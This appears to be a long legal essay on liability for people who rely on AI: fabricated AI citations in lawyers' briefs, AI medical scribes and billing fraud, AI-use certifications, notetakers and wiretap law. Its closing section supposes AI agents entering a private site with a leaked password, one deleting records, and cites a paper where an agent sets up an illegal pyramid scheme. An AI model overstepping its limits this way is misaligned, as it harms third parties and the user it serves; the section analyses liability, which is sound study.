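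A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, involuntary manslaughter and keeping a mischievous animal that killed a person. The trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder charge, reasoning that murder required her to have known that death was highly probable. An appeals court disagreed and said that disregarding a risk of serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court rejected both standards and held that murder of this kind requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life, "no more, and no less". A trial judge later reinstated the murder conviction and sentenced her to 15 years to life.

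Knoller knew what these two dogs had done, not just that big dogs sometimes bite. The equivalent for a software user would be knowing that the same tool had produced a series of false figures, whether she had seen them herself or heard about them from others. Thirty such incidents would make recklessness easy to prove, even if she had never read the company's warnings.

In the best-known case about automated driving, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Investigators concluded that she had been looking down toward the center console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it, too late to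 react. She had apparently been streaming a television show on her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Gaakeer thinks that any driver of an ordinary car who behaved this way would probably be liable, at least for negligence, and that automation has not yet made much difference to verdicts. An American case outside test programs offers some support for this. In 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a California freeway with Autopilot on, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and a judge gave him probation.

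Dutch courts have been no more willing to excuse drivers who rely on Autopilot. One man was fined €230 for holding his phone in a Tesla Model X. He argued that with Autopilot on he was no longer the driver, though he admitted that he kept touching the wheel because the system would otherwise switch itself off. On appeal he compared himself to a driving instructor, who may use a phone while a pupil drives. A court upheld the fine in 2019, because a person who activates and uses Autopilot is the actual driver. The ruling resembles the one on Packin's cruise control, and again it did not depend on what the man knew about the risk.

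Fault did matter in another Dutch case of the same year. A driver's Tesla left its lane and hit an oncoming car head-on, killing a person. Prosecutors charged him with causing the death recklessly or, failing that, through considerable carelessness. He said he had looked away for only a few seconds because he assumed Autosteer was on. The court gave this no weight and convicted him, calling four to five seconds of looking away "considerable" inattentiveness. At 80 kilometers an hour, a car covers about 100 meters in that time.

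Unlike the charity worker, who did not realize how much her automation was doing, he relied on automation that he only assumed was running. Under the MPC, his belief could help defeat a charge of recklessness, because a man who thinks the car is steering itself may not be conscious of the danger. It would help much less against negligence, since a reasonable driver would have checked that Autosteer was on, or would have kept watching the road even if it was.

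These drivers all had a legal duty to watch the road, and a crash could kill someone, so even a small chance of one could count as a substantial risk. Someone who polishes a report usually has a less definite duty, and the harm is often only financial. The nearest office equivalent to Vasquez is an employee whose job is to review an AI system's writing but who approves it without reading it. Like her, he cannot easily say he thought somebody else was checking.

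## Signing text that AI wrote or changed

Among people who sign AI text without reading it, judges have dealt most often with lawyers. Since 2023 they have ruled on many briefs citing cases or quotations that AI invented. Many of the lawyers said they had not known that the tool was AI, or that AI makes things up. None of these rulings is a criminal conviction. Judges punish lawyers for false citations with sanctions, such as a payment or a reprimand, which they can often impose without finding the state of mind that a crime would require.

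### What a judge has to find

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have support. A lawyer who sincerely believes a fake case is real can still break this rule, because courts judge her by what a reasonable lawyer would have done before filing. A violation is easier to prove than negligence under the *Model Penal Code*, which requires a gross departure from reasonable care.

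Other sanctions require bad faith. According to *United States of America v. Michael Cohen* (Furman, 2024), a judge in the federal courts of New York must find bad faith to sanction a lawyer under the court's inherent power, or under section 1927 of the federal judicial code, which makes lawyers pay for needlessly multiplying proceedings. The same is true under Rule 11 if the judge raises the issue instead of acting on an opponent's motion. For the inherent power, the evidence of bad faith must be clear and convincing, a standard between the "more likely than not" of most civil cases and the proof beyond reasonable doubt of a criminal trial.

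### Michael Cohen's "super-charged search engine"

Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's personal lawyer, had pleaded guilty to tax evasion and other crimes and wanted an early end to his court supervision. In November 2023 his lawyer, David Schwartz, drafted a motion for this. Another lawyer, Danya Perry, suggested through Cohen that it cite a few cases. Cohen, who had lost his law license, got three from Google Bard, a chatbot, and emailed them to Schwartz with summaries. Bard had made up all three, and Schwartz put them in the motion without looking them up.

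Cohen said he had not realized that Bard generated text and thought it was "a super-charged search engine". He had no access to legal databases and trusted Schwartz to check. Schwartz thought the cases came from Perry and relied on her reputation.

Judge Furman believed both men and sanctioned neither. He found Cohen's mistake about Bard surprising, given the press coverage, and noted that Google displayed reminders that Bard could be wrong. But he had no basis to doubt that Cohen thought the cases were real. He reasoned that knowingly supplying fakes would have been "downright irrational", because Schwartz, the government or the court would probably have discovered them. Schwartz had been negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but had not acted in bad faith. Judge Furman added that the government's lawyers had apparently missed the fakes too.

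The reasoning about Cohen would also apply in a criminal trial. His belief about the tool mattered because it made it plausible that he thought the cases were real. The argument that it would have been irrational to use false material knowingly would help other users less. The charity worker's 14 percent made a grant more likely, and the agency was unlikely to check it, so a jury could more easily think that someone in her position had seen the number and kept it.

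### A brief "enhanced" by ChatGPT

*Noland v. Land of the Free* (California Court of Appeal, 2025) is the clearest example of a lawyer using AI to polish his own writing. Amir Mostafavi, the plaintiff's lawyer, told the court that he wrote first drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them.

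Of the 23 case quotations in Mostafavi's opening brief, 21 were fake. One quoted a 1989 opinion as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that opinion, which concerns a real estate broker. Mostafavi also acknowledged relying on AI to support his citations, so this is not quite a case of an editing tool adding law that nobody asked for.

The lawyer said he had not known that AI often fabricates legal sources. The court accepted this but still ordered him to pay $10,000. The judges reasoned that lawyers have a basic duty to read the authorities they cite, and that even a superficial look at the literature would have alerted him, as would guidance the State Bar had published almost two years earlier. His state of mind did affect the amount. The court called $10,000 a "conservative" sanction because he said the errors were unintentional and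 expressed remorse. The judges also decided the appeal on its merits instead of dismissing it, because nothing suggested that his client knew about the fabrications.

A criminal court would have to give Mostafavi's ignorance more weight. A man who has never heard that AI invents sources, and who has not read the new text, neither knows that the text is false nor consciously disregards the risk that it is. If a jury believed him, he would not even be reckless under the Code. A prosecutor would probably ask why someone who saw no risk ran the briefs through several more programs to check for errors. Mostafavi could answer that he was looking for ordinary mistakes.

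### Nine citations, nine errors

In *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc.* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a lawyer, Glenn Ellis, drafted a brief opposing a short trial delay. Of the nine cases it cited, four did not support the point he cited them for, four came with fabricated quotations, and one did not exist and also came with a fabricated quotation.

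Ellis's account of what caused the errors changed. According to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* (2025), he first suspected that Grammarly and ProWritingAid, two editing programs with AI features, had inserted errors that Lexis+ AI, a legal research product, then failed to catch. In the version that Judge Amit Mehta relied on, Ellis had used an AI legal research tool to find authorities and copied its results into the brief. He thought that either he had put quotation marks around summaries or the tool had presented summaries as quotations. Judge Mehta did not find that an editing program had added anything, so the ruling is weak evidence that grammar checkers add false legal material.

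The ruling is better evidence of what judges mean by recklessness. In Washington, D.C., unlike New York, recklessness is enough for sanctions under section 1927. The court defined it as "deliberate action in the face of a known risk" whose likelihood or impact the person "inexcusably underestimates or ignores". Under this definition, a lawyer who inexcusably underestimates a known risk can still be reckless. The Code leaves that question open. Judge Mehta found Ellis reckless because he had relied exclusively on the tool and checked nothing, and ordered him to pay the other side's fees for two filings.

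The judge did not explain how Ellis knew of the risk, but Ellis seems to have done so himself. In 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, a Washington lawyer whose account matches his admits that he ignored a warning from Lexis and used its citations without checking them. This suggests that he had understood the warning at some point.

Catherine Dorsey, a lawyer at another firm, signed and filed the brief for Ellis while he was traveling. She said she had reviewed it and had no reason to suspect the citations, and her firm's lawyers said they did not know he had used AI. Judge Mehta cleared them without giving reasons. But not knowing about the AI may not protect co-counsel in other cases. In a 2026 trademark or patent dispute before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a senior lawyer from New York asked her local co-counsel to sign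 and file a memorandum whose citations neither had checked, and the judge found that both had violated their obligations. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports the penalties in what appears to be the same case. One lawyer had to pay $4,000, and the other only had to share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group.

A California appeals court has stated the principle behind such rulings. According to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), a lawyer who neither admitted nor denied using AI would fare no better than one who admitted it, because whoever signs is "responsible for the content of the brief." The court ordered the lawyer in that case to pay $7,500.

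### The same carelessness under different names

Judges describe unchecked AI citations with terms for criminal mental states, but they do not always use those terms in the criminal sense. They have called Schwartz negligent and Ellis reckless. Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings* reports that Judge Terry Moorer in Alabama called a lawyer's bogus citations in a drug case "more than mere recklessness" and fined him $5,000.

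*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) goes furthest. The court found that Rudy Renfer, a former government lawyer, "knowingly submitted a brief containing fabricated quotations", yet it traced the errors to his failure to verify what an AI tool had drafted. If "knowingly" covered only the act of submitting the brief, the finding would be true of nearly everyone who files such a brief. Under the Code, "knowingly" would also cover the fabrication. A prosecutor could not simply rely on the finding, because failing to verify a text does not by itself show that a person knew it contained fake quotations.

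One early ruling, in the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, does use a concept from criminal law. The judge found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he based that finding on "acts of conscious avoidance" and on false statements to the court. Conscious avoidance is another name for willful blindness, so the lawyers' refusal to confirm a suspicion counted against them much as it would in a criminal trial.

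### How many cases, and which tools

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had invented. The total was 2,334 on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models for the decline. He does not think the number is large, all things considered.

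Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database held 2,184 cases on October 10, so he added 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 cases in the database came from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters.

Vaquill's October breakdown shows that judges usually learn little about the software. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In 466 of the lawyers' entries, about four in five, the field for the tool reads "Implied" or "Unidentified". A sanctions judge rarely needs to know which program produced the error, but in a criminal case where the user says her word processor did it, the answer could decide the verdict.

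The lawyers' explanations suggest that many errors came from AI inside familiar products. A Louisiana lawyer quoted by 404 Media said she had verified her citations in Westlaw Precision and learned only afterwards that it included AI-assisted research. In the *Iovino Response to Show Cause Order*, a lawyer blamed generative AI in paid research subscriptions and in a Microsoft Word add-in. A Texas lawyer who still used a dictation phone said his law clerk had used AI without telling him. All of them were trying to avoid punishment, so their accounts are better evidence of which excuses lawyers expect a judge to believe than of the software's role in the errors.

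Checking with another AI tool can fail as well, as Mostafavi and Ellis found. An Oregon lawyer named Ghiorso said his staff had asked Google whether the cases in a brief were real. According to the judges, quoted in Gizmodo, Google's AI answer affirmed that many of the fabricated cases were real. Cohen had mistaken a chatbot for a search engine, whereas Ghiorso's staff used an actual search engine and got an AI-generated answer. A mistake like theirs would be a good defense to a charge that required knowledge, because they had checked and come to a false belief. Ghiorso still received a $10,000 penalty.

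### The same facts as false statements or perjury

The most commonly used federal false statement law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, punishes anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" requires a defendant to have known that making the statement was unlawful.

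None of the three lawyers could be convicted under Section 1001 for his brief, because the law exempts statements that a party or his lawyer submits to a judge in a court case. Congress left those to other laws and to sanctions. Without the exemption, Cohen would still have a complete defense, because he thought the cases were real. Mostafavi would too, unless the prosecution could show that he knew or strongly suspected what ChatGPT had added. Ellis's recklessness would not be enough to convict him.

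Unlike the others, Ellis and his co-counsel learned of some of the errors from the other side's reply, but did not withdraw the brief before the judge demanded an explanation. Learning of the errors in July does not mean they knew of them when they filed. But a user who repeats or vouches for a false statement after learning the truth makes a new statement, knowing it is false. The charity worker would be in the same position if the agency called to ask about the 14 percent and she said it was right.

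Perjury covers statements made under oath or in written declarations signed under penalty of perjury. The main federal statute applies to someone who willfully states a material matter that "he does not believe to be true". That wording is awkward for unread text, because a person who signs a page without reading it has no belief about a sentence that software added, and so literally does not believe it. The willfulness requirement protects her, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993) that perjury requires an intent to give false testimony, and that confusion, mistake or faulty memory is not enough.

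California law is stricter. Under section 125 of its Penal Code, making an unqualified statement without knowing whether it is true is equivalent to making a statement one knows is false. But jurors are told that a defendant who actually believed the statement is not guilty. Someone who skims a declaration and assumes the wording is her own probably does believe it, while someone who has no idea what it says may not.

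In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota, the state submitted an expert declaration that cited invented sources. Its author, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception, had drafted it with help from the AI model GPT-4o. He explained that he had left notes to himself to add citations, and that GPT-4o had apparently treated the notes as requests and made some up. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino called the explanation plausible but refused to consider the declaration. On those facts, Hancock lacked the intent that perjury requires, although he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury.

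### A doctor and her AI scribe

The mental state the government must prove for a false claim on public money depends on whether it prosecutes or sues. The criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 287, applies to a person who submits a claim "knowing" that it is false. The civil False Claims Act, the basis of the Athena lawsuit, defines "knowingly" more broadly to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether the information is true. It requires no intent to defraud. Under the civil act, the government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim.

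Suppose Ines, a family doctor, uses an AI scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. She reviews and signs each note, and her office uses it to bill Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. One day she signs a draft without reading it. The draft records that she changed the dose of a patient's heart medicine, but she had only mentioned the possibility. The recorded change supports a more expensive billing code, so Medicare pays too much.

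Like Dana, the billing clerk who missed the 14, Ines has a defense under the criminal statute because she did not know that the claim was false. She is at greater risk under civil law. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the False Claims Act concerns what the defendant actually thought, and that a person acts recklessly if she is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submits it anyway. If Ines has corrected invented dose changes in earlier notes, she is probably reckless when she stops reading the notes, though a year without an error would help her, as it would Dana.

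The Court left open whether a person who never noticed a risk can still be reckless because the risk was so obvious. An older decision, *United States v. Krizek* (1997), suggests how that might work. A psychiatrist's wife submitted his bills with little idea of how long he had spent with each patient, and he did not review them. On one day the bills added up to more than 22 hours of treatment. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this was reckless disregard, which it described as an extreme form of gross negligence. A doctor who lets software fill in her bills and never looks at them has made much the same choice. Her errors may be harder to spot, since a single changed dose does not stand out the way a 22-hour day does.

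The penalties grow with the number of claims. If the scribe adds billable work to one note in fifty and Ines signs 4,000 Medicare notes a year, about 80 claims will be false. If each brought in an extra $40, the government would lose $3,200. Triple damages would be $9,600, but the minimum penalties would come to more than $1.1 million. A court might find that total unconstitutionally excessive, but the risk still gives her a strong reason to read the notes.

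Her signature can also be evidence that she read the note. New Jersey's health care fraud statute lets jurors infer that a practitioner who signed a bill or other document had read it, though they do not have to. A log showing that she signed thirty notes in two minutes would be strong evidence that she had not read them, but it would also help to prove that she was reckless.

Ines would be in an even worse position if the software ended each note with a line such as "I have personally reviewed this note for accuracy." By signing, she would also be making a statement about her own conduct. She would know it was false because she hadn't reviewed the note, even if she didn't know about the false dose. A prosecutor would still have to show that the line was material, for instance that Medicare would have treated an unreviewed note differently.

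She also cannot ignore an error she discovers later. Federal law requires a provider who identifies a Medicare overpayment to report and return it, generally within 60 days. Knowingly keeping the money can violate the False Claims Act even if the original claim was an innocent mistake.

### Certifying that no AI was used

Some judges have responded to fake citations by requiring lawyers to certify whether they used AI. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began asking lawyers at the start of a case to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human being would check anything it drafted. Judge Michael Newman in Ohio banned AI in the preparation of filings, but exempted information from legal research services and from search engines such as Google. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all its cases and decided against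 it, according to Vaquill. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* and imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm, according to Steptoe.

Suppose Helen files a brief with a signed statement, under penalty of perjury, that she used no generative AI to prepare it. While researching, she typed a case name into a search engine and read the AI summary that appeared above the results. Later she accepted what she thought was a grammar correction, and an AI feature in her word processor rewrote two sentences. Every citation in the brief is accurate.

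The rewritten sentences make her statement false because AI produced part of the text. The summary is harder to classify. If she scrolled past it, she hardly used it, but if it led her to a case that she then read and cited, a judge could reasonably say that she used it. Judge Newman's exemption would settle the question about the summary in her favor, but it would not obviously cover the word processor.

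Helen's criminal intent now depends on whether she knew the software used AI, which usually doesn't matter. It did not help the charity worker to show that she didn't know the button ran an AI model, because her false statement was about attendance. Helen's statement is about AI, so if she read every word of the new sentences but still believed that no AI was involved, she has not committed perjury.

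She might instead know that her grammar checker uses AI but think that "generative AI" means chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many people picture a chatbot when they think of AI, so jurors could well believe her. Perjury prosecutions often fail when the defendant reasonably understood an ambiguous phrase in a way that made her answer true. A certificate that named the features it covered, including rewriting tools and search summaries, would leave much less room for that defense.

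Alice told her colleague that she did not want to know whether her plug-in wrote text with AI. She would be in far more trouble over this certificate than over a false report, because the certificate covers the fact she avoided learning. Even Helen, who suspected nothing, would find it harder than most users to say that the question never occurred to her, because it was on the certificate.

It would be easier to sanction her than to convict her, because a judge acting on an opponent's motion could ask whether she had made a reasonable inquiry into her own software. That might mean checking the settings or asking whoever manages the office's computers, though what she learned could be out of date after the next update.

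Judge Starr's wording avoids most of the difficulty because it lets a lawyer certify that either AI drafted nothing or a human checked what it drafted. A lawyer who has checked every sentence and citation herself can truthfully certify this even if she doesn't know whether her word processor used AI.

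## Assistants that record conversations by default

AI notetakers are assistants that record a video meeting, transcribe it and write a summary. Many join meetings automatically and can record without the host's knowledge. A person who edits with AI can read the new version before she sends it, but a host who didn't know about a recording finds out only after it exists. Federal and California law both make it a crime to record some conversations, but only if the recording is intentional. A host's guilt can therefore depend on whether she intended a recording that her software started by itself.

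### How a notetaker joins a meeting

People who sign up for Otter.ai, a notetaker with millions of users, may let it connect to their calendars. According to *An Uninvited Guest* (Vosburg, 2026), by a technologist at Carleton College, the software then searches their upcoming events for Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams links, joins those meetings and starts transcribing. It keeps doing this after they stop using the product, so a free trial from last year can still put a notetaker in this week's meetings.

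Vosburg was responding to a faculty member who said Otter had joined a Google Meet call uninvited. Nobody had pressed "record", and the faculty member found out only when a transcript arrived by email. In Vosburg's tests, the notetaker announced itself, appeared in the list of participants and could not enter until the host admitted it. Otter's browser extension showed Vosburg, as the user, a pop-up but recorded the call without notifying the other participants. Each time, he had either started the recording himself or enabled automatic recording earlier. He suspects that most uninvited notetakers join because a user did one of these things and forgot.

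Otter's account holders can check which meetings it will join. According to a 2024 help page from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, a user who turns off automatic joining sees how many upcoming meetings the notetaker was due to attend, but this doesn't help someone who has forgotten that the feature exists.

Some hosts never chose to record their meetings. *Configuring Network-Level Notetaker Settings*, a help page from the software company Coworker, describes default settings under which the notetaker joins internal and external meetings on behalf of everyone in an organization. Users can override this for particular meetings, but only if they know about it.

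### Consent from one person or from everyone

The federal Wiretap Act (*Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023) applies to anyone who "intentionally intercepts" a wire, oral or electronic communication, or procures someone else to do it. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. But the Act lets a private person record a conversation if she is a party to it or if one of the parties has consented in advance, unless her purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong).

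A host who records her own meeting usually commits no federal crime, even if she does it secretly and on purpose, because she is a party to the conversation. Her state of mind matters more when she is absent. If an AI notetaker linked to her calendar attends a meeting she skips, or stays after she hangs up, she is not a party to what it records and needs the consent of someone who is.

California is stricter than states such as Texas, where one person's consent is enough to record a conversation. The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) punishes a person who records a confidential communication "intentionally and without the consent of all parties". A first offense carries a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment or both. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) lists eight other states that require everyone's consent,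 including Florida, Illinois and Pennsylvania. California has also applied its rule to some recordings made elsewhere, so a host in Texas can't safely ignore it.

In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a speaker reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording, even if the speakers don't want to keep it secret. A notetaker that everyone can see in the list of participants makes that expectation harder to defend.

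### The detective and the birdwatcher

In 1965 Harvey Smith, a California businessman, thought an employee was leaking information and hired a private detective, Edward Bynon, to hide microphones in his offices. Bynon left the voice-activated recorder on its automatic setting to test it, and that evening it recorded a meeting Smith was holding. When prosecutors later charged Smith with bribery and perjury and wanted to use the recording, he argued that Bynon had made it illegally. He said the recording was intentional because Bynon had meant to switch on the machine.

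Justice Sullivan rejected that argument in the California Supreme Court's *People v. Superior Court* (1969). He imagined a birdwatcher who sets out to record wild birds and accidentally picks up two poachers talking. Punishing him would be "absurd", because the crime is to intend to record a confidential conversation, not just to intend to make a recording. According to the opinion, a person has that intention in either of two situations:

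1. He uses the equipment with the purpose or desire of recording a confidential conversation.
2. He knows "to a substantial certainty" that using it will record one.

These correspond closely to purpose and knowledge in the Model Penal Code. The California Supreme Court sent the question of what Bynon had intended back to the trial judge. Its definition was guidance for him and concerned an earlier version of the recording law, but courts were still quoting it in 2021 and 2022. Under that definition, a recording that starts by default can be intentional if the host knows about the default, but not if the host switches on the program without realizing that it will record confidential conversations.

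The federal definition seems narrower. Congress replaced "willfully" with "intentionally" in the Wiretap Act in 1986, and the Senate committee's report explained that the interception must be the person's "conscious objective". In 2003 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this to Pharmatrak, which measured traffic on drug makers' websites. Pharmatrak had assured its clients it would not collect personal information, but its software picked some up. The court held that inadvertent interception is not a violation, and the trial judge later ruled for the company because it had not acted intentionally. Read literally, the federal test does not cover a host who knows that a notetaker will run but would prefer that it didn't. A jury might still infer that someone who keeps letting it run wants the transcripts.

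### The lawsuits against Otter and its competitors

The notetaker lawsuits are civil suits against the vendors, not prosecutions of hosts. Federal wiretap prosecutions of any kind are rare. TRAC Reports, which compiles data on federal enforcement, shows one prosecution and one conviction under the section for fiscal year 2026.

Justin Brewer filed the first Otter suit, *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, in a federal court in California on August 15, 2025. Brewer, who had no Otter account, had taken part in a Zoom meeting that February in which another person used the notetaker. He alleges that he did not know the company itself would keep his words and use them to train its AI. According to his complaint, Otter asks the meeting's host for permission only if the host is not an account holder, and never asks the other participants. The setting that would email them a warning beforehand is off by default.

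Brewer sought to represent people whom Otter had recorded, but excluded account holders and hosts who had authorized the notetaker. He also quoted Otter's privacy policy, which tells account holders to make sure they have the necessary permission from co-workers, friends and others. A host who had read that instruction would have difficulty claiming she believed Otter had asked everyone for permission.

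Other plaintiffs sued, and the cases became *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. Otter argued that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims under the federal and California recording laws and Illinois's biometric privacy law to go forward, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but let the plaintiffs amend them.

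According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the judge let the plaintiffs go on arguing that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper because they had plausibly alleged that it used the conversations for its own commercial purposes. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes the judge as holding that Otter was an eavesdropper, which overstates a ruling made before any evidence was considered.

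Similar suits are at an early stage:

- **Granola.** In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in July 2026 in the same federal court, the plaintiff objects to a notetaker that captures sound from the user's own computer, so no extra participant appears. Notices to the others are optional. As Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, the plaintiff needs to overcome the federal rule that one person's consent is enough, and relies on the exception for recordings made to commit a crime or tort. The exception requires an independent wrong, and the plaintiff points to Granola's alleged violations of California's recording law and other laws. That would be a poor argument against a host who only wanted notes.
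- **Fireflies.** In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in Illinois in December 2025, a woman who attended a nonprofit's virtual meeting is suing over voiceprints, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (2026). Her claim is under the biometric law and does not depend on the meaning of "intentionally" in the wiretap statutes. Another Fireflies suit was pending in California in the summer of 2026.
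- **Google.** The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* allege that Google switched on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. A judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because they had not identified any personal data that Gemini actually accessed, as Wen reports. They have since filed an amended complaint.

None of these rulings decides what a host intended. The case closest to a host's position may be *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), in which a patient sued a company that used an AI phone service. The court held that Heartland was not liable for simply using the service, according to Inside Class Actions, a law firm's blog.

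### Three hosts and one recording

Four financial advisers in Los Angeles each hold a video call with a client about the client's debts. An AI notetaker records all four calls. Each client has dialed in by phone and can't see the list of participants, and nobody mentions the notetaker. The advisers are parties to the calls, so the recording itself carries little risk for them under federal law. The California charge depends on what each adviser knew.

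Teresa linked the notetaker to her calendar in January because she wanted a record of her client calls, so she acted with purpose, the clearest kind of intention. If she had forgotten the setting by June, when the call took place, she could say she had no thought of recording anyone that day. A prosecutor would answer that she acted in January, when she wanted to record exactly this kind of conversation. A student who linked his calendar to get notes on public lectures, and years later took a job that involved confidential calls, is closer to the birdwatcher, and the prosecutor's answer would not work against him.

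Teresa might also have believed that the notetaker asked everyone for permission. The California definition covers her intention to record a confidential conversation, but it doesn't settle whether she must also have known that her client had not consented. Section 2.02(4) of the Model Penal Code would extend the required mental state to the lack of consent, but California has not adopted the Code.

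Owen's employer switched on the notetaker for the whole firm. He read the announcement and left the setting alone. He may not have wanted the recording, but he started the call knowing it would happen, and that knowledge is enough for the California offense. He is in a similar position to the man who lost because he knew his browser saved what he viewed. Owen would have a better defense if the notetaker had often failed to join, or if it could join only when he let it in and he didn't remember doing so.

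Lucy works at the same firm but was on leave when the announcement went out, and nobody has ever sent her a transcript. She did not intend to record anything, so her case is easier than the birdwatcher's. She could have checked the settings, but section 632 does not punish careless recording. Even a strong suspicion may not be enough, because "substantial certainty" is a stricter standard than the "high probability" that courts require for willful blindness. A prosecutor would search her inbox for earlier transcripts, since one she had opened would make her ignorance much harder to believe.

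A device may also record when its settings suggest it won't. In Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*, a user alleges that his smart glasses recorded several conversations although he had not said the trigger words. If so, he knew more about his device than Lucy knew about hers and still did not intend the recordings.

### The host who keeps the transcript

Sam, the fourth adviser, knew no more than Lucy until the notetaker emailed him a transcript the next morning. He read it and saved it in the client's file. His later approval did not make the recording intentional, because he did not intend it when the software made it. Unlike the laws on illegal images, neither statute punishes possession of a recording, so saving the transcript is not a separate offense.

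Using or disclosing the transcript can be a separate federal offense. Sections 2511(1)(c) and (d) of the Wiretap Act apply to a person who intentionally discloses or uses the contents of a communication, "knowing or having reason to know" that someone obtained them through an illegal interception. If Sam sends the transcript to a colleague, he discloses it intentionally. He could meet the knowledge requirement by having reason to know about the interception, even if he didn't actually know about it and that ignorance would have excused the recording.

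But the interception must have violated the statute, and Sam's did not, because he was a party to the call and had not intended to record it. The prosecution would have to show that the vendor had intercepted the call illegally. The vendor was not a party, so it would normally rely on a participant's consent, and no participant on Sam's call knew about the notetaker. The vendor might argue that Sam's employer had consented for him by enabling the feature. In Smith's case, the California judges decided a related question, holding that a person who records at the direction of a participant is exempt only if the participant knew of the recording and intended that particular conversation to be recorded.

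If the vendor's interception was illegal, Sam could be guilty of the disclosure offense for forwarding the transcript. He would at least need reason to know the facts that made the interception illegal, such as that no one had consented. His lawyer could argue that he also needed reason to know it was illegal, which is a lot to expect while courts are still deciding whether vendors eavesdrop.

California's section 632 has no similar provision on later use. Section 631, which covers wiretapping by outsiders, does punish using or communicating information obtained that way, so Sam's liability under that section would again depend largely on what the vendor had done.

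A notetaker can also disclose a conversation automatically. According to the complaint in *Waninger v. Marathon Engineering*, filed on August 12, 2026, managers in New Jersey dismissed Lindsay Waninger in a virtual meeting and kept talking after she left, and one said her replacement should be "a relatively strapping young man". Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026) explains that the company's notetaker was still running and emailed her the transcript because it was configured to do so. She is suing for sex discrimination, not illegal recording. If the managers did not realize that she would get the transcript, they did not disclose it intentionally.

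Sam now knows that the notetaker joins his meetings. If he leaves the setting on for his next call and doesn't tell the client, he will be recording intentionally, as Owen did.

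## Agents that go beyond their instructions

A notetaker does much the same thing in every meeting, so a host who knows its default settings knows roughly what it will do. An agent works out its own steps toward a goal, and some of those steps can be crimes that its user neither asked for nor approved. The user's liability for such a crime depends mainly on what she wanted and expected.

Suppose three bicycle shop owners each want to know what a wholesaler charges other shops for a popular model. Each owner has an agent that can browse the web and fill in forms. Each agent gets into the wholesaler's private dealer site with a password that somebody had leaked online.

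- Leah asked her agent to find out the wholesale price. It had never done anything improper before.
- Colin typed the same request, but he had seen in the logs that his agent had entered private sites in two of its last five searches.
- Bruno told his agent to break into the dealer site and copy the price list. It did so, and then it also deleted the wholesaler's order records.

### A lawful goal and an unlawful method

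*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper about agents that commit crimes with the help of people they hire, opens with a user in much the same position as Leah. The user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people on a freelance site, and they register a company, arrange its finances and hold weekly meetings. The user comes back to find the scheme running and is shocked.

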